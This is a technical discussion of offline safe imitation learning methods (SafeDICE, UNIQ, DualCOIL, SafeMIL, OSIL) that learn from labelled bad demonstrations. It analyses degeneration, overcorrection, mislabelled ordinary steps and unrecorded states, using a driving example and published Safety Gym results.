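A policy that clones only recorded actions will not learn anything that no driver did, such as reversing away from a junction. It can still learn the emergency stop, because a few drivers made one. UNIQ weights each recorded action by exp(Q − V), so an action that is 35 times rarer than another can match its total weight if its Q is 3.6 higher. The policy also cannot learn a better action that nobody recorded.

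### Degeneration in the SafeDICE experiments

Jang and colleagues use the word *degeneration* for policies that fall into abnormal behaviour. They saw it most often with DExperts, a 2021 method for steering language models that combines models of wanted and unwanted text. For the control tasks they turned it into a training objective:

min over π: −E_unlabelled[log π(a|s)] + λ · E_bad[log π(a|s)].

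The first term is plain cloning, and the second lowers the probability of the recorded bad actions. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so this objective can also improve without limit. At the amber light it equals

−Σ (U(a) − λ · N(a)) · log π(a).

As long as every bracket is positive, the solution is proportional to U − λ · N, the same result as subtraction. The bracket for driving on is 0.34 − 0.599λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.57. Above that value, training can keep lowering the objective without limit by pushing the probability of driving on closer to zero. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its actions, so endlessly pushing down the probability of one action can disturb the others.

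This threshold is the smallest ratio of unlabelled to bad density, which SafeDICE computes as its estimate of α. The classifier in DWBC has the same threshold for its setting η, because its loss for driving on contains the same bracketed expression. But DWBC's cloning weights stay between 0 and 1, so the runaway term affects the policy only indirectly. Jang and colleagues found that DWBC's results in the walking task depended strongly on η and that DWBC sometimes degenerated too.

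With continuous states, the threshold may offer little protection because an exact state-action pair from the labelled data will almost never appear in the unlabelled data. A large network can learn to recognise the labelled pairs and keep lowering their probability at any λ above zero. This should be easier with fewer labelled pairs. Jang and colleagues found that DExperts degenerated easily when given few labelled trajectories, but they did not test this explanation.

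The table compares DExperts with plain cloning in their five tasks. Returns are on a normalised scale.

| Task | Cloning: return | DExperts: return | Cloning: cost | DExperts: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 100.2 | 100.3 | 184 | 186 |
| Two-legged walker | 98.4 | 95.2 | 152 | 173 |
| Four-legged walker | 100.2 | 97.1 | 178 | 179 |
| Robot, goal | 94.1 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
| Robot, buttons | 88.6 | 86.3 | 98.2 | 97.3 |

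DExperts lowered the cost by about 1 per cent at best, and its return was lower than cloning's in four of the five tasks. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But the DExperts results come from the best of eight values of λ, the lowest of which, 0.01, makes the objective almost plain cloning. Even with λ chosen favourably, DExperts gained no clear benefit from the bad demonstrations.

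Jang and colleagues also ran the methods in a simple grid of six rooms, where the good route to the goal leads right and the bad one leads down. They implemented DExperts by subtracting λ times the bad policy's probabilities from the unlabelled policy's. The results varied widely with λ, and some policies still took the bad route while others behaved unlike any of the demonstrations. DWBC was also sensitive to its setting, but SafeDICE and preference ranking avoided the bad route completely.

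Jang and colleagues also count preference ranking's drop in return on the pole-balancing task as degeneration. They do not explain the drop, but the method's weights may be responsible. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length depend only on the difference in total reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and some rewards can be negative. The method uses these rewards as cloning weights. Unless the code keeps them all positive, a negative weight pushes the policy away from the demonstrated action, again without limit.

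### Choosing λ without trials

The driving company cannot safely compare values of λ on the road, and it cannot identify a good value from the measures it can compute from its recordings.

One such measure is how well the policy predicts unlabelled actions that the company kept out of training. At the amber light, the average prediction loss (the negative log-probability of the recorded action) is 1.14 at λ = 0, 1.47 at 0.5 and 5.10 at 0.8. This measure always favours λ = 0, which is plain cloning. Another measure is how often the policy does what bad drivers usually do. At those three values, it continues through the light 34, 11 and 0.02 per cent of the time, so this measure always favours a higher λ. Neither measure shows where the policy starts to replace bad driving with emergency stops. The value of the training objective does not help either, because changing λ changes the objective.

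A value of λ that works on one data set may not suit another. At λ = 0.5, the policy keeps driving 11 per cent of the time when half of the unlabelled drivers are bad and 53 per cent of the time in the worst UNIQ mixture. The company would need to know what share of the unlabelled drivers are bad to tell which case applied.

Researchers could use simulators in the published experiments. Jang and colleagues gave DExperts and DWBC the best of eight settings, an advantage neither method would have in real offline use, so SafeDICE's lower costs are more impressive than they would be in an equal comparison. Hoang and colleagues found that DualCOIL works with a broad range of λ, which is encouraging, but they also needed test scores to establish this.

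Hoang and colleagues present UNIQ as needing no settings beyond those of ordinary inverse Q-learning. It has no λ, but the strength of its penalty has a similar effect. With the quadratic penalty, doubling that strength halves the rewards for a given policy, which gives the policy's entropy more weight relative to the push away from bad behaviour. A company using UNIQ would still have to choose this strength without running trials.

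The mixture formula suggests a check that needs no driving, although it is not a published test. Good drivers cannot take an action more than 1/(1 − α) times as often as the unlabelled drivers do. If half of the data is bad, good drivers make emergency stops at most 2 per cent of the time, so a policy that makes them 5.5 per cent of the time must be overcorrecting. At the amber light, this check would limit λ to about 0.27, but the policy would still drive on 24 per cent of the time, about three times as often as good drivers. The check also requires an estimate of α and reliable action frequencies in each state, which are hard to get when states and actions are continuous.

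## Good behaviour lost along with the bad

A method that limits how hard training pushes the policy must still identify which behaviour to push it away from. A bad trajectory is mostly ordinary driving, but its label covers every step, so a policy trained to avoid it can unlearn the ordinary driving too.

### Three unsafe steps in a hundred

Suppose each bad trajectory has 100 steps, with the car driving through a red light in three and driving normally in the other 97. Also suppose half of the unlabelled trajectories come from bad drivers. What a classifier learns about the 97 ordinary steps depends on whether good drivers also take them.

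If good drivers only do the same ordinary driving, that driving makes up 97 per cent of the bad data and 98.5 per cent of the unlabelled data. The classifier's best output for ordinary driving is then about 0.5, and subtraction leaves the weight of that driving almost unchanged.

But suppose the bad drivers all took a short cut through the town centre, while the good drivers used the ring road. Then none of the 97 ordinary steps appears in a good trajectory, so the classifier cannot distinguish them from the red-light offences.

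| Share of good drivers' steps spent on the same ordinary driving | Output for red light | Output for ordinary driving | Weight of red light | Weight of ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the policy never turns off the ring road into the town centre. This lowers its return unless the ring road also leads to the destination. If the car ends up in the town centre anyway, it may still run red lights, because weighted cloning only compares actions recorded in the same state. If every action recorded there has the same tiny weight, the policy copies the bad drivers.

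Methods that maximise distance from the bad drivers have trouble even in the top row, where good and bad drivers do the same things 97 per cent of the time, so the total variation distance between them is only 0.03. A car parked where no bad driver ever stopped has a distance of 1, the maximum. So even a bounded objective scores parking above careful driving unless another term keeps the policy near the recordings.

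Limited data makes the problem worse, because the classifier can memorise the labelled trajectories. In the top row, learning the real difference between the two data sets gives a loss only 0.2 per cent lower than always outputting 0.5, while memorising can bring the loss close to zero.

The labelled trajectories in Safety Gym had a higher share of unsafe steps than the three in a hundred assumed here, but most of the behaviour in them was still harmless. Episodes there normally last 1,000 steps, and an unsafe step normally has a cost of 1. With those settings, the average costs that Hoang and colleagues list for these trajectories mean that about 8 per cent of steps were unsafe in the simple robot's goal task and 25 per cent in the car's button task.

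In the six-room grid of Jang and colleagues, the good and bad policies behave alike in some places, but SafeDICE avoided the bad route. It also followed the good route in a harder version, where the labelled and unlabelled bad demonstrations mixed two bad policies in different proportions. These results match the top row of the table, but a grid has so few states that the demonstrations cover each one many times.

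Hoang and colleagues also trained policies on the bad demonstrations alone, with no unlabelled data. One version used UNIQ's objective and another lowered the probability of every recorded action. Both gave inconsistent results, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to the lack of good trajectories. Without those, nothing in the data distinguishes the ordinary steps from the unsafe ones. The second version also has no limit on how far it lowers the probabilities, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

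Hoang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with whole-trajectory labels and suggest extracting the good parts of bad trajectories, but they leave this to future work.

### Returns in the UNIQ comparison

UNIQ had the lowest cost in all twelve Safety Gym comparisons, but it usually had the lowest return as well. Each cell below gives the average returns when 50, 80 and 94 per cent of the unlabelled data is bad. The last row does not depend on this percentage.

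| Method | Robot, goal | Car, goal | Robot, buttons | Car, buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 26.8 / 27.1 / 27.1 | 32.0 / 34.1 / 35.2 | 25.9 / 29.2 / 30.6 | 14.1 / 21.0 / 24.8 |
| SafeDICE | 26.6 / 27.0 / 27.1 | 29.8 / 33.5 / 35.1 | 23.0 / 28.8 / 30.3 | 11.8 / 21.4 / 24.7 |
| UNIQ | 20.7 / 23.4 / 26.4 | 21.0 / 27.9 / 34.3 | 8.8 / 10.3 / 14.9 | 2.3 / 5.1 / 14.0 |
| Cloning safe data only | 25.9 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 4.4 |

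The losses were largest in the button tasks. When half of the data was bad, the simple robot had a return of 8.8 and a cost of 12.2 under UNIQ, compared with 25.9 and 92.9 under plain cloning. The car had a return of 2.3 and a cost of 35.9 under UNIQ, compared with 14.1 and 132.3 under plain cloning.

Hoang and colleagues' explanation that no high-return options remained is partly right, because the unsafe agents pressed buttons much more successfully than the safe ones. But half of the unlabelled trajectories in these comparisons came from safe agents, and the simple robot's safe agent averaged a return of 15.6. So the recordings contained safer behaviour with nearly twice the return of UNIQ's policy.

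### Comparison with good data alone

Cloning only the safe trajectories shows how much safe behaviour lowers the return. In the simple robot's button task, the resulting policy had a return of 16.4. Safe behaviour therefore accounts for 9.5 of the 17.1 points that separate UNIQ from plain cloning, but does not explain the other 7.6. In the car's button task, it accounts for 9.7 of the 11.8 points.

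UNIQ had a lower cost than the safe-data policy in five of the twelve comparisons, and in all five it also had a lower return. Hoang and colleagues attribute the lower costs to UNIQ's training, which, unlike cloning, teaches it to avoid bad demonstrations.

Some of this extra caution is justified, because the safe data still included some unsafe behaviour. In the simple robot's button task, the policy cloned from these data had an average cost of 29.1, above the limit of 25. A method that also has examples of violations can try to remove the violations that remain.

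UNIQ cut the cost well below the limit, though. If the robot used the safe-data policy in 76 per cent of episodes and UNIQ's policy in the other 24 per cent, its average cost would be 25 and its average return 14.6. Meeting the limit therefore did not require a return as low as 8.8.

The clearest evidence of overcorrection comes from the simple robot's goal task, where safety requires giving up almost no return. With half of the data bad, UNIQ had a return of 20.7 and a cost of 23.5. The safe agent that produced half of the recordings did better on both measures, with a return of 25.3 and a cost of 22.3. The policy cloned from that agent's recordings had a return of 25.9 and a cost of 26.0. UNIQ's return was a fifth lower than the cloned policy's, and the difference between their costs was smaller than the variation between runs.

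In the simple robot's button task with 94 per cent bad data, UNIQ had a lower return than the safe-data policy (14.9 against 16.4) and a higher cost (55.5 against 29.1), so it had lost good behaviour while keeping some of the bad. In the car's button task with the same mixture, UNIQ's return recovered to more than three times the safe-data policy's, but unsafe behaviour also came back, and its cost was 2.5 times as high.

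The two simulated running tasks show little overcorrection. With five labelled bad trajectories, UNIQ's policies had returns of 2,661 and 2,838, compared with 2,751 and 2,830 for the safe agents, and slightly lower costs. In the first task, raising the number of bad trajectories from one to ten lowered the return from 2,755 to 2,662, a loss of only about 3 per cent, although the cost was already zero. The extra bad examples may therefore have made that policy a little too cautious.

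### SafeDICE's low return in the button task

Jang and colleagues also report a low return in their button task, which used the simple robot, and call it desirable. They mix up the good and bad demonstrations in their main text, but their argument otherwise makes sense, because the good demonstrations had low returns and very low costs.

| Button task | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | 8.3 | 12.1 |
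| Bad demonstrations | 21.9 | 166.1 |
| Plain cloning | 88.6 (normalised) | 98.2 |
| SafeDICE | 71.5 (normalised) | 70.7 |

A policy that behaved like the good demonstrations would earn only 38 per cent of the bad demonstrations' return. SafeDICE's return was 19 per cent below plain cloning's, a modest loss by comparison. Its cost was still nearly six times that of the good demonstrations, and 30 per cent of its runs broke the safety limit. The policy had changed too little, so its lower return is not a sign of overcorrection.

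The goal task is a useful check for overcorrection because its good and bad demonstrations earned almost the same return (19.9 and 20.0). On this task, SafeDICE reduced the cost from 51.5 to 39.5, and the normalised return fell from 94.1 to 92.0. Even if overcorrection caused all of that drop, its effect was small.

### Finding the unsafe steps

SafeMIL and OSIL try to preserve ordinary behaviour by learning a cost for each step from comparisons between bad and unlabelled data. In the red-light example, this works when good drivers share the ordinary steps. A cost of 1 on every ordinary step would add 97 to a bad trajectory's total and 98.5 to the average unlabelled one, giving the bad trajectory a slightly lower total. A cost of 1 on every red-light step would add 3 to the bad trajectory's total and 1.5 to the unlabelled average, so training favours putting the cost on red-light steps.

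When only bad drivers use the town centre, the same training wrongly teaches the model that driving there is dangerous. Penalising the ordinary steps now adds 97 to the total penalty for a bad trajectory and 48.5 to that for the average unlabelled one, which widens the gap between them far more than penalising the red-light steps does.

Even when good drivers share the ordinary steps, each comparison needs many steps. If SafeMIL compared one random step from each data set, 96 per cent of the comparisons would contain no red-light step. With bags of 128 steps, the bag from the bad data set would contain more red-light steps than the bag from the unlabelled set 72 per cent of the time. Burnwal and colleagues found that larger bags made SafeMIL safer in a swimming task, up to a point. With bags of 128 segments, safety was similar whether each segment had one, five or ten steps.

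Burnwal and colleagues tested both methods on six simulated tasks from a public collection. Three limit the speed of a walking or swimming robot. In the other three, a simple robot circles an area, reaches goals or presses buttons. For each task, they used 50 labelled bad trajectories and trained with five random seeds. SafeMIL's unlabelled set contained 200 trajectories, some from the lowest-cost quarter and some from the highest-cost quarter. OSIL's unlabelled set covered the full range of costs.

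Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL was safer than every other method in the three speed-limited tasks, without losing return. It was also safer in the goal task, but it was only competitive in the button task, and preference ranking was safer in the circling task. The headline claim that SafeMIL is 3.7 times better than the best earlier method is a median over all six tasks, so it doesn't show these weaker results.

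Burnwal and colleagues report more consistent results for OSIL. Its costs were low in all six tasks, about as low as those of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and its returns remained competitive. Most of the other methods also learned low-cost behaviour in the two-legged walking task, so that task does little to distinguish OSIL from them.

The improvement factors of 3.7 and 2.8 are hard to interpret because both papers measure cost relative to a reference policy, which has a normalised cost of zero. Suppose the reference policy has an actual cost of 20, the best earlier method 57 and the new method 30. The new method cuts the actual cost by a factor of 1.9, but it cuts the excess over the reference from 37 to 10, a factor of 3.7. If the published factors come from normalised costs, as the plots suggest, they overstate the reduction in actual cost whenever the reference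 policy has a cost above zero.

The reference may also be a poor standard of safety, so a policy could match it and still be unsafe. SafeMIL's reference was COptiDICE, which learns from true rewards and costs. When Jang and colleagues ran COptiDICE on their own button data, its cost was 111, compared with 98 for plain cloning and 71 for SafeDICE. OSIL used a different reference algorithm, so its normalised costs have a different zero point from SafeMIL's.

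Burnwal and colleagues used a reward threshold to select their data, so even the low-cost trajectories succeeded at the task, which makes return easier to preserve. UNIQ's button data contained many safe trajectories with low returns, which makes losing high-return behaviour much more likely. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that OSIL's need for many high-return trajectories is a key limitation.

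SafeMIL also discards much of what its cost model learns, because it gives each trajectory a single weight. If each of the three red-light steps has a cost of 1 and β is 1, the weight of the other 97 steps falls to about 0.05, ignoring discounting. Weighting each step by one minus its own cost would keep the ordinary steps at full weight.

Burnwal and colleagues tried such step weights in the swimming and goal tasks and found similar return and safety. Perhaps the good trajectories already contained the ordinary behaviour, so discarding the bad ones lost little. Or the learned costs may not have separated the unsafe steps from their neighbours sharply enough to matter. Step weights can also preserve behaviour that leads up to an unsafe step. For example, if only crossing a red light has a high cost, a step in which the car speeds up towards the light keeps its full weight.

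OSIL's critic can handle that case because it estimates future cost. But OSIL's contrastive loss encourages the model to treat steps in the same short segment alike, so ordinary steps next to an offence may also receive a high cost. Burnwal and colleagues tried segment lengths from 2 to 30 in the circling task and found that shorter ones worked better. They attribute this to short segments capturing the relation between nearby steps. Another possible explanation is that shorter segments spread high cost to fewer harmless steps, but they did not test this.

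Neither method can separate the offences from the ordinary driving when all the town-centre recordings come from bad drivers. The company would need extra information, such as a reviewer's note of when each offence happened. Adding these notes might take an afternoon, as there are only a few dozen labelled trajectories.

### Telling overcorrection from caution

A policy can always lower its cost by doing less. A fair test therefore compares UNIQ with a mixture that uses the safe-data policy in some episodes and leaves the robot parked in the rest, earning no return and incurring no cost. The last column below gives the mixture's return when its average cost equals UNIQ's. The rows are the five comparisons in which UNIQ had a lower cost than the safe-data policy.

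| Task and bad share | UNIQ's cost | UNIQ's return | Return with parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, goal, 50% | 23.5 | 20.7 | 23.4 |
| Car, goal, 50% | 15.4 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| Robot, buttons, 50% | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Robot, buttons, 80% | 19.1 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Car, buttons, 50% | 35.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

These are rough calculations from the published averages. UNIQ does better than the mixture in two rows and worse in three, though variation between runs could explain most of the gaps. In the two better rows, its policy has learned something more useful than staying idle, even if it is more cautious than the limit requires. The company could get the same safety and a higher return in the other three by leaving some cars in the garage, but it would need a set of certified good recordings.

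Researchers could also check where a policy's behaviour changes. Simulators record the cost of every step, so researchers can separate situations close to a hazard from those far away. A cautious policy should differ from the unsafe agent near hazards and otherwise behave much like the safe agent. If it also hesitates on an empty road, it has lost behaviour unrelated to the hazard.

The most direct experiment would train the same method twice on the same trajectories, once with the usual whole-trajectory labels and once with labels on only the costly steps and the few steps before them. If the second policy earned a higher return at the same cost, the difference would measure how much good behaviour the whole-trajectory labels had removed.

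## States and actions the recordings do not cover

Labelling individual steps would protect the good behaviour in bad trajectories, but it would not help with behaviour missing from the data. Three kinds of gap matter for the driving company. An *unlabelled offence* is a kind of bad behaviour that no labelled demonstration shows. If the labelled drivers all ran red lights and none tailgated, tailgating is an unlabelled offence, even if it is common in the other recordings. An *unrecorded state* is a situation that appears in no recording, such as a car half off the road after a skid. An *untried action* is one that no driver took in a recorded state, such as reversing away from a junction.

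| Gap | Policy from weighted cloning | Policy taken directly from learned action values |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled offence | Copies it at least as often as the unlabelled drivers commit it | May prefer it, because it differs from the labelled offences |
| Unrecorded state | Does whatever the network generalises from other states | Same |
| Untried action | Almost never takes it, if the network fits the data well | May take it, if the network overestimates its value |

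### How "unlike the bad examples" becomes "good"

All the methods described so far identify bad behaviour by its resemblance to the labelled trajectories. If those trajectories show drivers running red lights, the methods treat tailgating much like careful driving, because it does not resemble running a red light.

This problem is most extreme in DualCOIL. At λ = 0.5, its weight for a recorded pair is (d_good/d_U)² · (d_U/d_bad), and it estimates the second factor as (1 − c)/c, where c is the output of the classifier for bad demonstrations. If the good-data term stays fixed, an output of 0.01 multiplies the weight by 99 and an output of 0.0001 multiplies it by 9,999. Both outputs mean only that the pair does not resemble the ten labelled bad trajectories, and the difference between them may depend on little more than how long the classifier trained. Hoang and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for seven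 of their 18 data sets, which raises the two multipliers to 985 and about a million.

The good-data term can offset this effect. If both classifiers output 0.01 for an unfamiliar pair, its weight is 1/99 at any λ below 1. But the outputs come from separate networks, so they can differ. If the classifier for bad demonstrations outputs 0.0001 instead, the weight at λ = 0.5 rises to 1.02, about the same as for a pair equally common in all the data sets.

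Methods without good demonstrations have no such term. SafeDICE gives an unlabelled offence its highest subtraction weight, as in the motorway speeding example. With the quadratic penalty used earlier to analyse UNIQ, the reward for a state-action pair that never occurs in the bad data cannot be negative. Methods that rank trajectories, including SafeMIL and OSIL, have the same problem, because they can improve the ranking by assigning a low cost to anything that appears only in the unlabelled set.

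A better algorithm cannot solve this without more information. Two companies could have identical recordings and identical labels on red-light runners, but only one of them might consider tailgating an offence. Any training method would give both companies the same policy, which would be wrong for at least one of them. The company that objects to tailgating might still benefit if tailgaters also tend to run red lights. SafeMIL, for example, weights whole trajectories, so it would then remove some tailgating along with the red-light offences.

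### Small errors and unrecorded states

Distributional shift gets worse as a journey goes on because errors compound. Once a small error has carried a cloned policy away from the recorded states, the policy is more likely to make another, since less of its training data is relevant there.

Suppose the policy has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of leaving the recorded states and never returns. On a journey of 100 steps, it spends about 5 steps outside them on average. On a journey ten times as long, it spends about 368 steps outside, which is about 75 times as many. If the policy instead had a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step, it would spend about 10 of the 1,000 steps outside.

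Weighted cloning gives no training signal in an unrecorded state, because its objective contains only recorded state-action pairs. The network still outputs an action there, but the action depends on which recorded states the network treats as similar. Training on two kinds of driver can lead the policy into such states. For example, a policy that approaches a junction like a careful driver and then accelerates like a reckless one may arrive at a speed that neither group ever reached.

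Robot navigation offers some evidence of how policies fail in new surroundings. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach a target without a map, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. They collected the training data in one 10-by-10-metre environment, then tested the policies there and in two others. The table lists the percentages of runs that ended in a collision or ran out of time, first for the training environment, then for the second and third. Implicit Q-learning is an offline method that learns action values from recorded rewards.

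| Training method | Collisions (%) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning successful runs | 5.3 / 3.3 / 30.7 | 1.3 / 12.0 / 0.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning, successful runs | 6.0 / 3.6 / 27.4 | 1.4 / 10.8 / 1.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, successes and collisions mixed | 7.2 / 4.8 / 32.4 | 2.0 / 10.8 / 0.4 |

All three policies usually succeeded in the training environment. In the second environment they often ran out of time, and in the third they crashed in more than a quarter of runs. The third environment may be harder, so unfamiliar states may not explain the whole increase in crashes. But a policy's success in the training environment did not indicate whether it would time out or crash elsewhere.

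### Untried actions and overestimated values

A policy that picks the action with the highest learned value can fail in a different way, by choosing untried actions whose values the network overestimates. Suppose the recordings contain one action in some state, with a true value of 10, and the network estimates it accurately. Another twenty actions have a true value of 8 but do not appear in the recordings, and the network's estimates for them contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of those twenty estimates will average 13.6, so the policy will almost always choose an untried action with a true value of 8 over the recorded action with a true value of 10.

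If the policy could practise, it would try the action, and the results would correct the overestimate. In offline training it cannot, so the error remains. Because the value of an action includes the discounted value of the state that follows, an overestimate in one state also raises the estimated values of the actions that lead there.

UNIQ's exact objective also encourages high Q-values for untried actions. It rewards a high value V(s₀) in the starting states, and V sums exp(Q) over all actions, including untried ones. Raising Q for an untried action in a starting state therefore improves the objective, and no recording of that action counteracts the increase. If no recorded step returns to that state, Q can rise without limit. In the practical version, Hoang and colleagues compute V from recorded actions only. This removes the incentive, but the values of untried actions still depend on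 how the network generalises.

UNIQ's final cloning step avoids most of this danger. Hoang and colleagues compared it with the standard approach in inverse Q-learning, which takes the policy directly from Q. On the four Safety Gym tasks, with 80 per cent bad data and five training seeds, the directly extracted policies fluctuated much more during training and were less stable across tasks.

This ablation is the most direct test of untried actions in these papers, but it measured stability, not how often the policies chose such actions. Instability can also occur without untried actions. In the DualCOIL experiments, Hoang and colleagues compared two cloning methods that used only recorded actions, one with weights based on Q and the other on Q − V. The second method often oscillated and gave too much weight to poor transitions, which they attribute to errors in V. Untried actions are a likely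 cause of UNIQ's instability, but the ablation does not show that they are the only one.

Another UNIQ ablation trained policies on the bad demonstrations alone, which created all the gaps at once. The data no longer included the careful drivers' states, and nearly all the remaining actions were ones to avoid. A policy that moves away from every recorded action has to move towards untried ones, so the inconsistent results are unsurprising.

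Cloning can also produce a policy that takes unrecorded actions. DualCOIL's policy network outputs a single bell curve over actions, squashed into the allowed range. If half the good drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the best-fitting curve is centred between them, so the car's most likely action is to drive straight at the obstacle, which no driver did. Labelling the bad trajectories would not help, because both recorded actions are good. OSIL's policy can also take unrecorded actions, because of its critic.

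### How many bad demonstrations are enough

Jang and colleagues varied the number of labelled bad trajectories in the two-legged walking task, using 50, 20, 10 and 5. They expected safety to decline gradually as the number fell, and found that SafeDICE's advantage over the other methods grew. Preference ranking did about as well as SafeDICE with many labels but was sensitive to their number. DWBC was less sensitive but did worse than SafeDICE throughout. Ten labels were enough for SafeDICE in the main experiment, where almost none of its runs broke the safety limit.

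Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ with 25, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 bad trajectories in the two Safety Gym goal tasks, always with the mixture that is 80 per cent bad. Using more bad trajectories tended to lower the cost for every method, and UNIQ benefited most. With enough of them, its cost fell below that of a policy cloned from safe data alone.

The tests on the two running tasks, whose simulated robots resemble a cheetah and an ant, used only 1, 5 and 10 bad trajectories. The table gives the average costs, and the safety limit is 25.

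| Task and method | 1 bad trajectory | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, UNIQ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cheetah, SafeDICE | 575.5 | 553.9 | 550.2 |
| Cheetah, DWBC | 823.0 | 578.8 | 311.0 |
| Ant, UNIQ | 16.9 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Ant, SafeDICE | 506.5 | 464.4 | 439.7 |
| Ant, DWBC | 507.5 | 494.5 | 470.5 |

One trajectory was enough for UNIQ, probably because an average bad trajectory in these tasks contains more than 600 examples of speeding, assuming a penalty of 1 per unsafe step. In the simple robot's goal task, the same calculation gives about 81 unsafe steps, and in each trajectory the robot comes near only a few of the possible arrangements of hazards.

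With one labelled run in the cheetah task, DWBC produced a policy that ran faster and less safely than the unsafe agent whose behaviour it was supposed to avoid. The policy had a cost of 823 and a return of 3,721, compared with 627 and 3,027 for the agent. The classifier may have learned to recognise the single labelled run and given high weights to faster runs simply because they did not resemble it. Both cost and return fell as the number of labels rose to ten. Hoang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

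DualCOIL also worked with a single bad trajectory, and Hoang and colleagues report that ten were enough for its best performance in all eight walking, running and robot-hand tasks. Without bad demonstrations, it needed three to five good ones to perform at its best. They estimate that two to five bad trajectories help about as much as one good trajectory on these benchmarks.

That ratio probably depends on how the data was built. The bad demonstrations came from the same collections as the unlabelled data, and copies of them stayed in the unlabelled set, so the labelled examples showed exactly the kind of behaviour the policy had to avoid. For UNIQ, too, the labelled trajectories and the bad ones hidden in the unlabelled data came from the same unsafe agent.

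These experiments test how many labelled examples of a bad behaviour a method needs, and none of them leaves a kind of bad behaviour out of the labelled demonstrations entirely. Even the harder version of the six-room grid in *SafeDICE* included labelled demonstrations from both bad policies.

Labelling more trajectories can help with rare offences if the company picks them at random from all its bad recordings. The table gives the chance that a set of labelled trajectories contains no examples of an offence.

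| Labelled trajectories | Offence in 5% of bad trajectories | Offence in 1% of bad trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 500 | Practically 0% | 0.7% |

The company's labels come from reports, though, and no number of red-light reports will reveal tailgating if nobody reports it.

Safety Gym would allow a direct test because it penalises robots both for entering hazards and for touching obstacles. Researchers could label as bad only the trajectories that enter hazards, leave obstacle collisions in the unlabelled data, and measure the two violations separately. Both should fall if avoidance generalises from hazards to obstacles. If the method instead treats unfamiliar behaviour as good, collisions should stay near the level of plain cloning or rise.

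### The worst runs in the pole-balancing task

SafeDICE's average cost in the pole-balancing task was 155, compared with 184 for plain cloning, and 34 per cent of its runs broke the safety limit, compared with 48 per cent for cloning. In the worst tenth of runs, SafeDICE's average cost was slightly higher than cloning's, at 404 compared with 393, a difference of several times the standard error. Both figures are well above 317, the average cost of a bad demonstration.

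Jang and colleagues explain that the cart starts in a random position, and that some positions make a violation unavoidable. In their own comparison, COptiDICE, which had the same recordings plus the true rewards and costs, broke the limit in only 6 per cent of runs, and the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of 184. At most about 6 per cent of starting positions can therefore make a violation unavoidable, which leaves most of SafeDICE's violations unexplained.

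The recordings seem to have contained enough information to handle most of the difficult starts, so a lack of recorded states is probably not the main problem. SafeDICE may have failed to separate good from bad behaviour at those starts, or small errors may have led its policy into states where most of the recordings were bad. Running both policies from the same starting positions and comparing the states they reach with the recorded ones would help distinguish these explanations.

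### What theory guarantees

In its exact form, SafeDICE restricts the policy to state-action pairs in the recordings, and DualCOIL does the same only when λ is below 1. In both cases, the objective contains a KL divergence from a distribution built from the recordings, and that divergence is infinite for any policy that visits an unrecorded pair. UNIQ's objective has no such term, so UNIQ relies on its final cloning step to keep the policy to recorded pairs.

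The exact solution is only a target, however, and the trained network approximates it. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the actions of the trained policy and those of the target policy, measured over the states that the target policy visits. The distance between their stationary distributions is then at most

ε/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, an average error of 1 per cent per step allows a distance of 1, the maximum, so the bound guarantees nothing. A guarantee of at most 0.1 would require an average error of at most 0.1 per cent per step. In practice, policies often do much better than the bound because many errors are harmless or easy to correct.

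Guarantees for offline reinforcement learning usually require the data to cover only what a good policy would do, not every state and action. The mixture formula provides this coverage, because no state-action pair can be more than 1/(1 − α) times as common in good behaviour as in the unlabelled data.

But those guarantees assume that the data include rewards, and the company's data do not. Its recordings may cover careful driving completely but have no labels to show which parts are careful. If an offence is unlabelled, having many recordings of it can be harmful, because the policy has more examples to copy.

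### Pessimism, failure data and correction

*Pessimism* lowers the estimated value of actions for which the data provide little evidence. In the example with twenty untried actions, subtracting two standard deviations from each uncertain estimate would reduce the average highest value from 13.6 to 7.6. The policy would then choose an untried action over the recorded one, which has a value of 10, in only about 7 per cent of such states. But it would also miss most of the good untried actions. One with a true value of 14 would have an average estimate of 8 after the subtraction.

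Pessimism conflicts with training to avoid bad demonstrations when all the data for a state comes from bad drivers. Suppose the only recordings of cars approaching a junction at high speed come from bad drivers, who all drive through. Pessimism favours driving through because that is the only action with data, while training to avoid bad demonstrations favours any other action, and the recordings don't show which is safer.

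Capping DualCOIL's factor for bad data would be a mild form of pessimism. With a cap of 10, classifier outputs of 0.01 and 0.0001 would have the same effect. Nobody has published a test of this, but a related result suggests caution. Hoang and colleagues clipped the exponent in their original objective to between −7 and 7. This prevented numerical failures, but the clipped version did worse than the linear version and failed to learn some tasks. The clipping may not be the cause, because the two versions also had different objectives.

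Another approach is to add recordings of failures and use them only to learn values. Wang and colleagues do this in the navigation task, where the agent is rewarded for reaching the target and penalized for collisions. Their method trains the value networks on both successful and collision data, but the policy clones only the successful steps, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated value.

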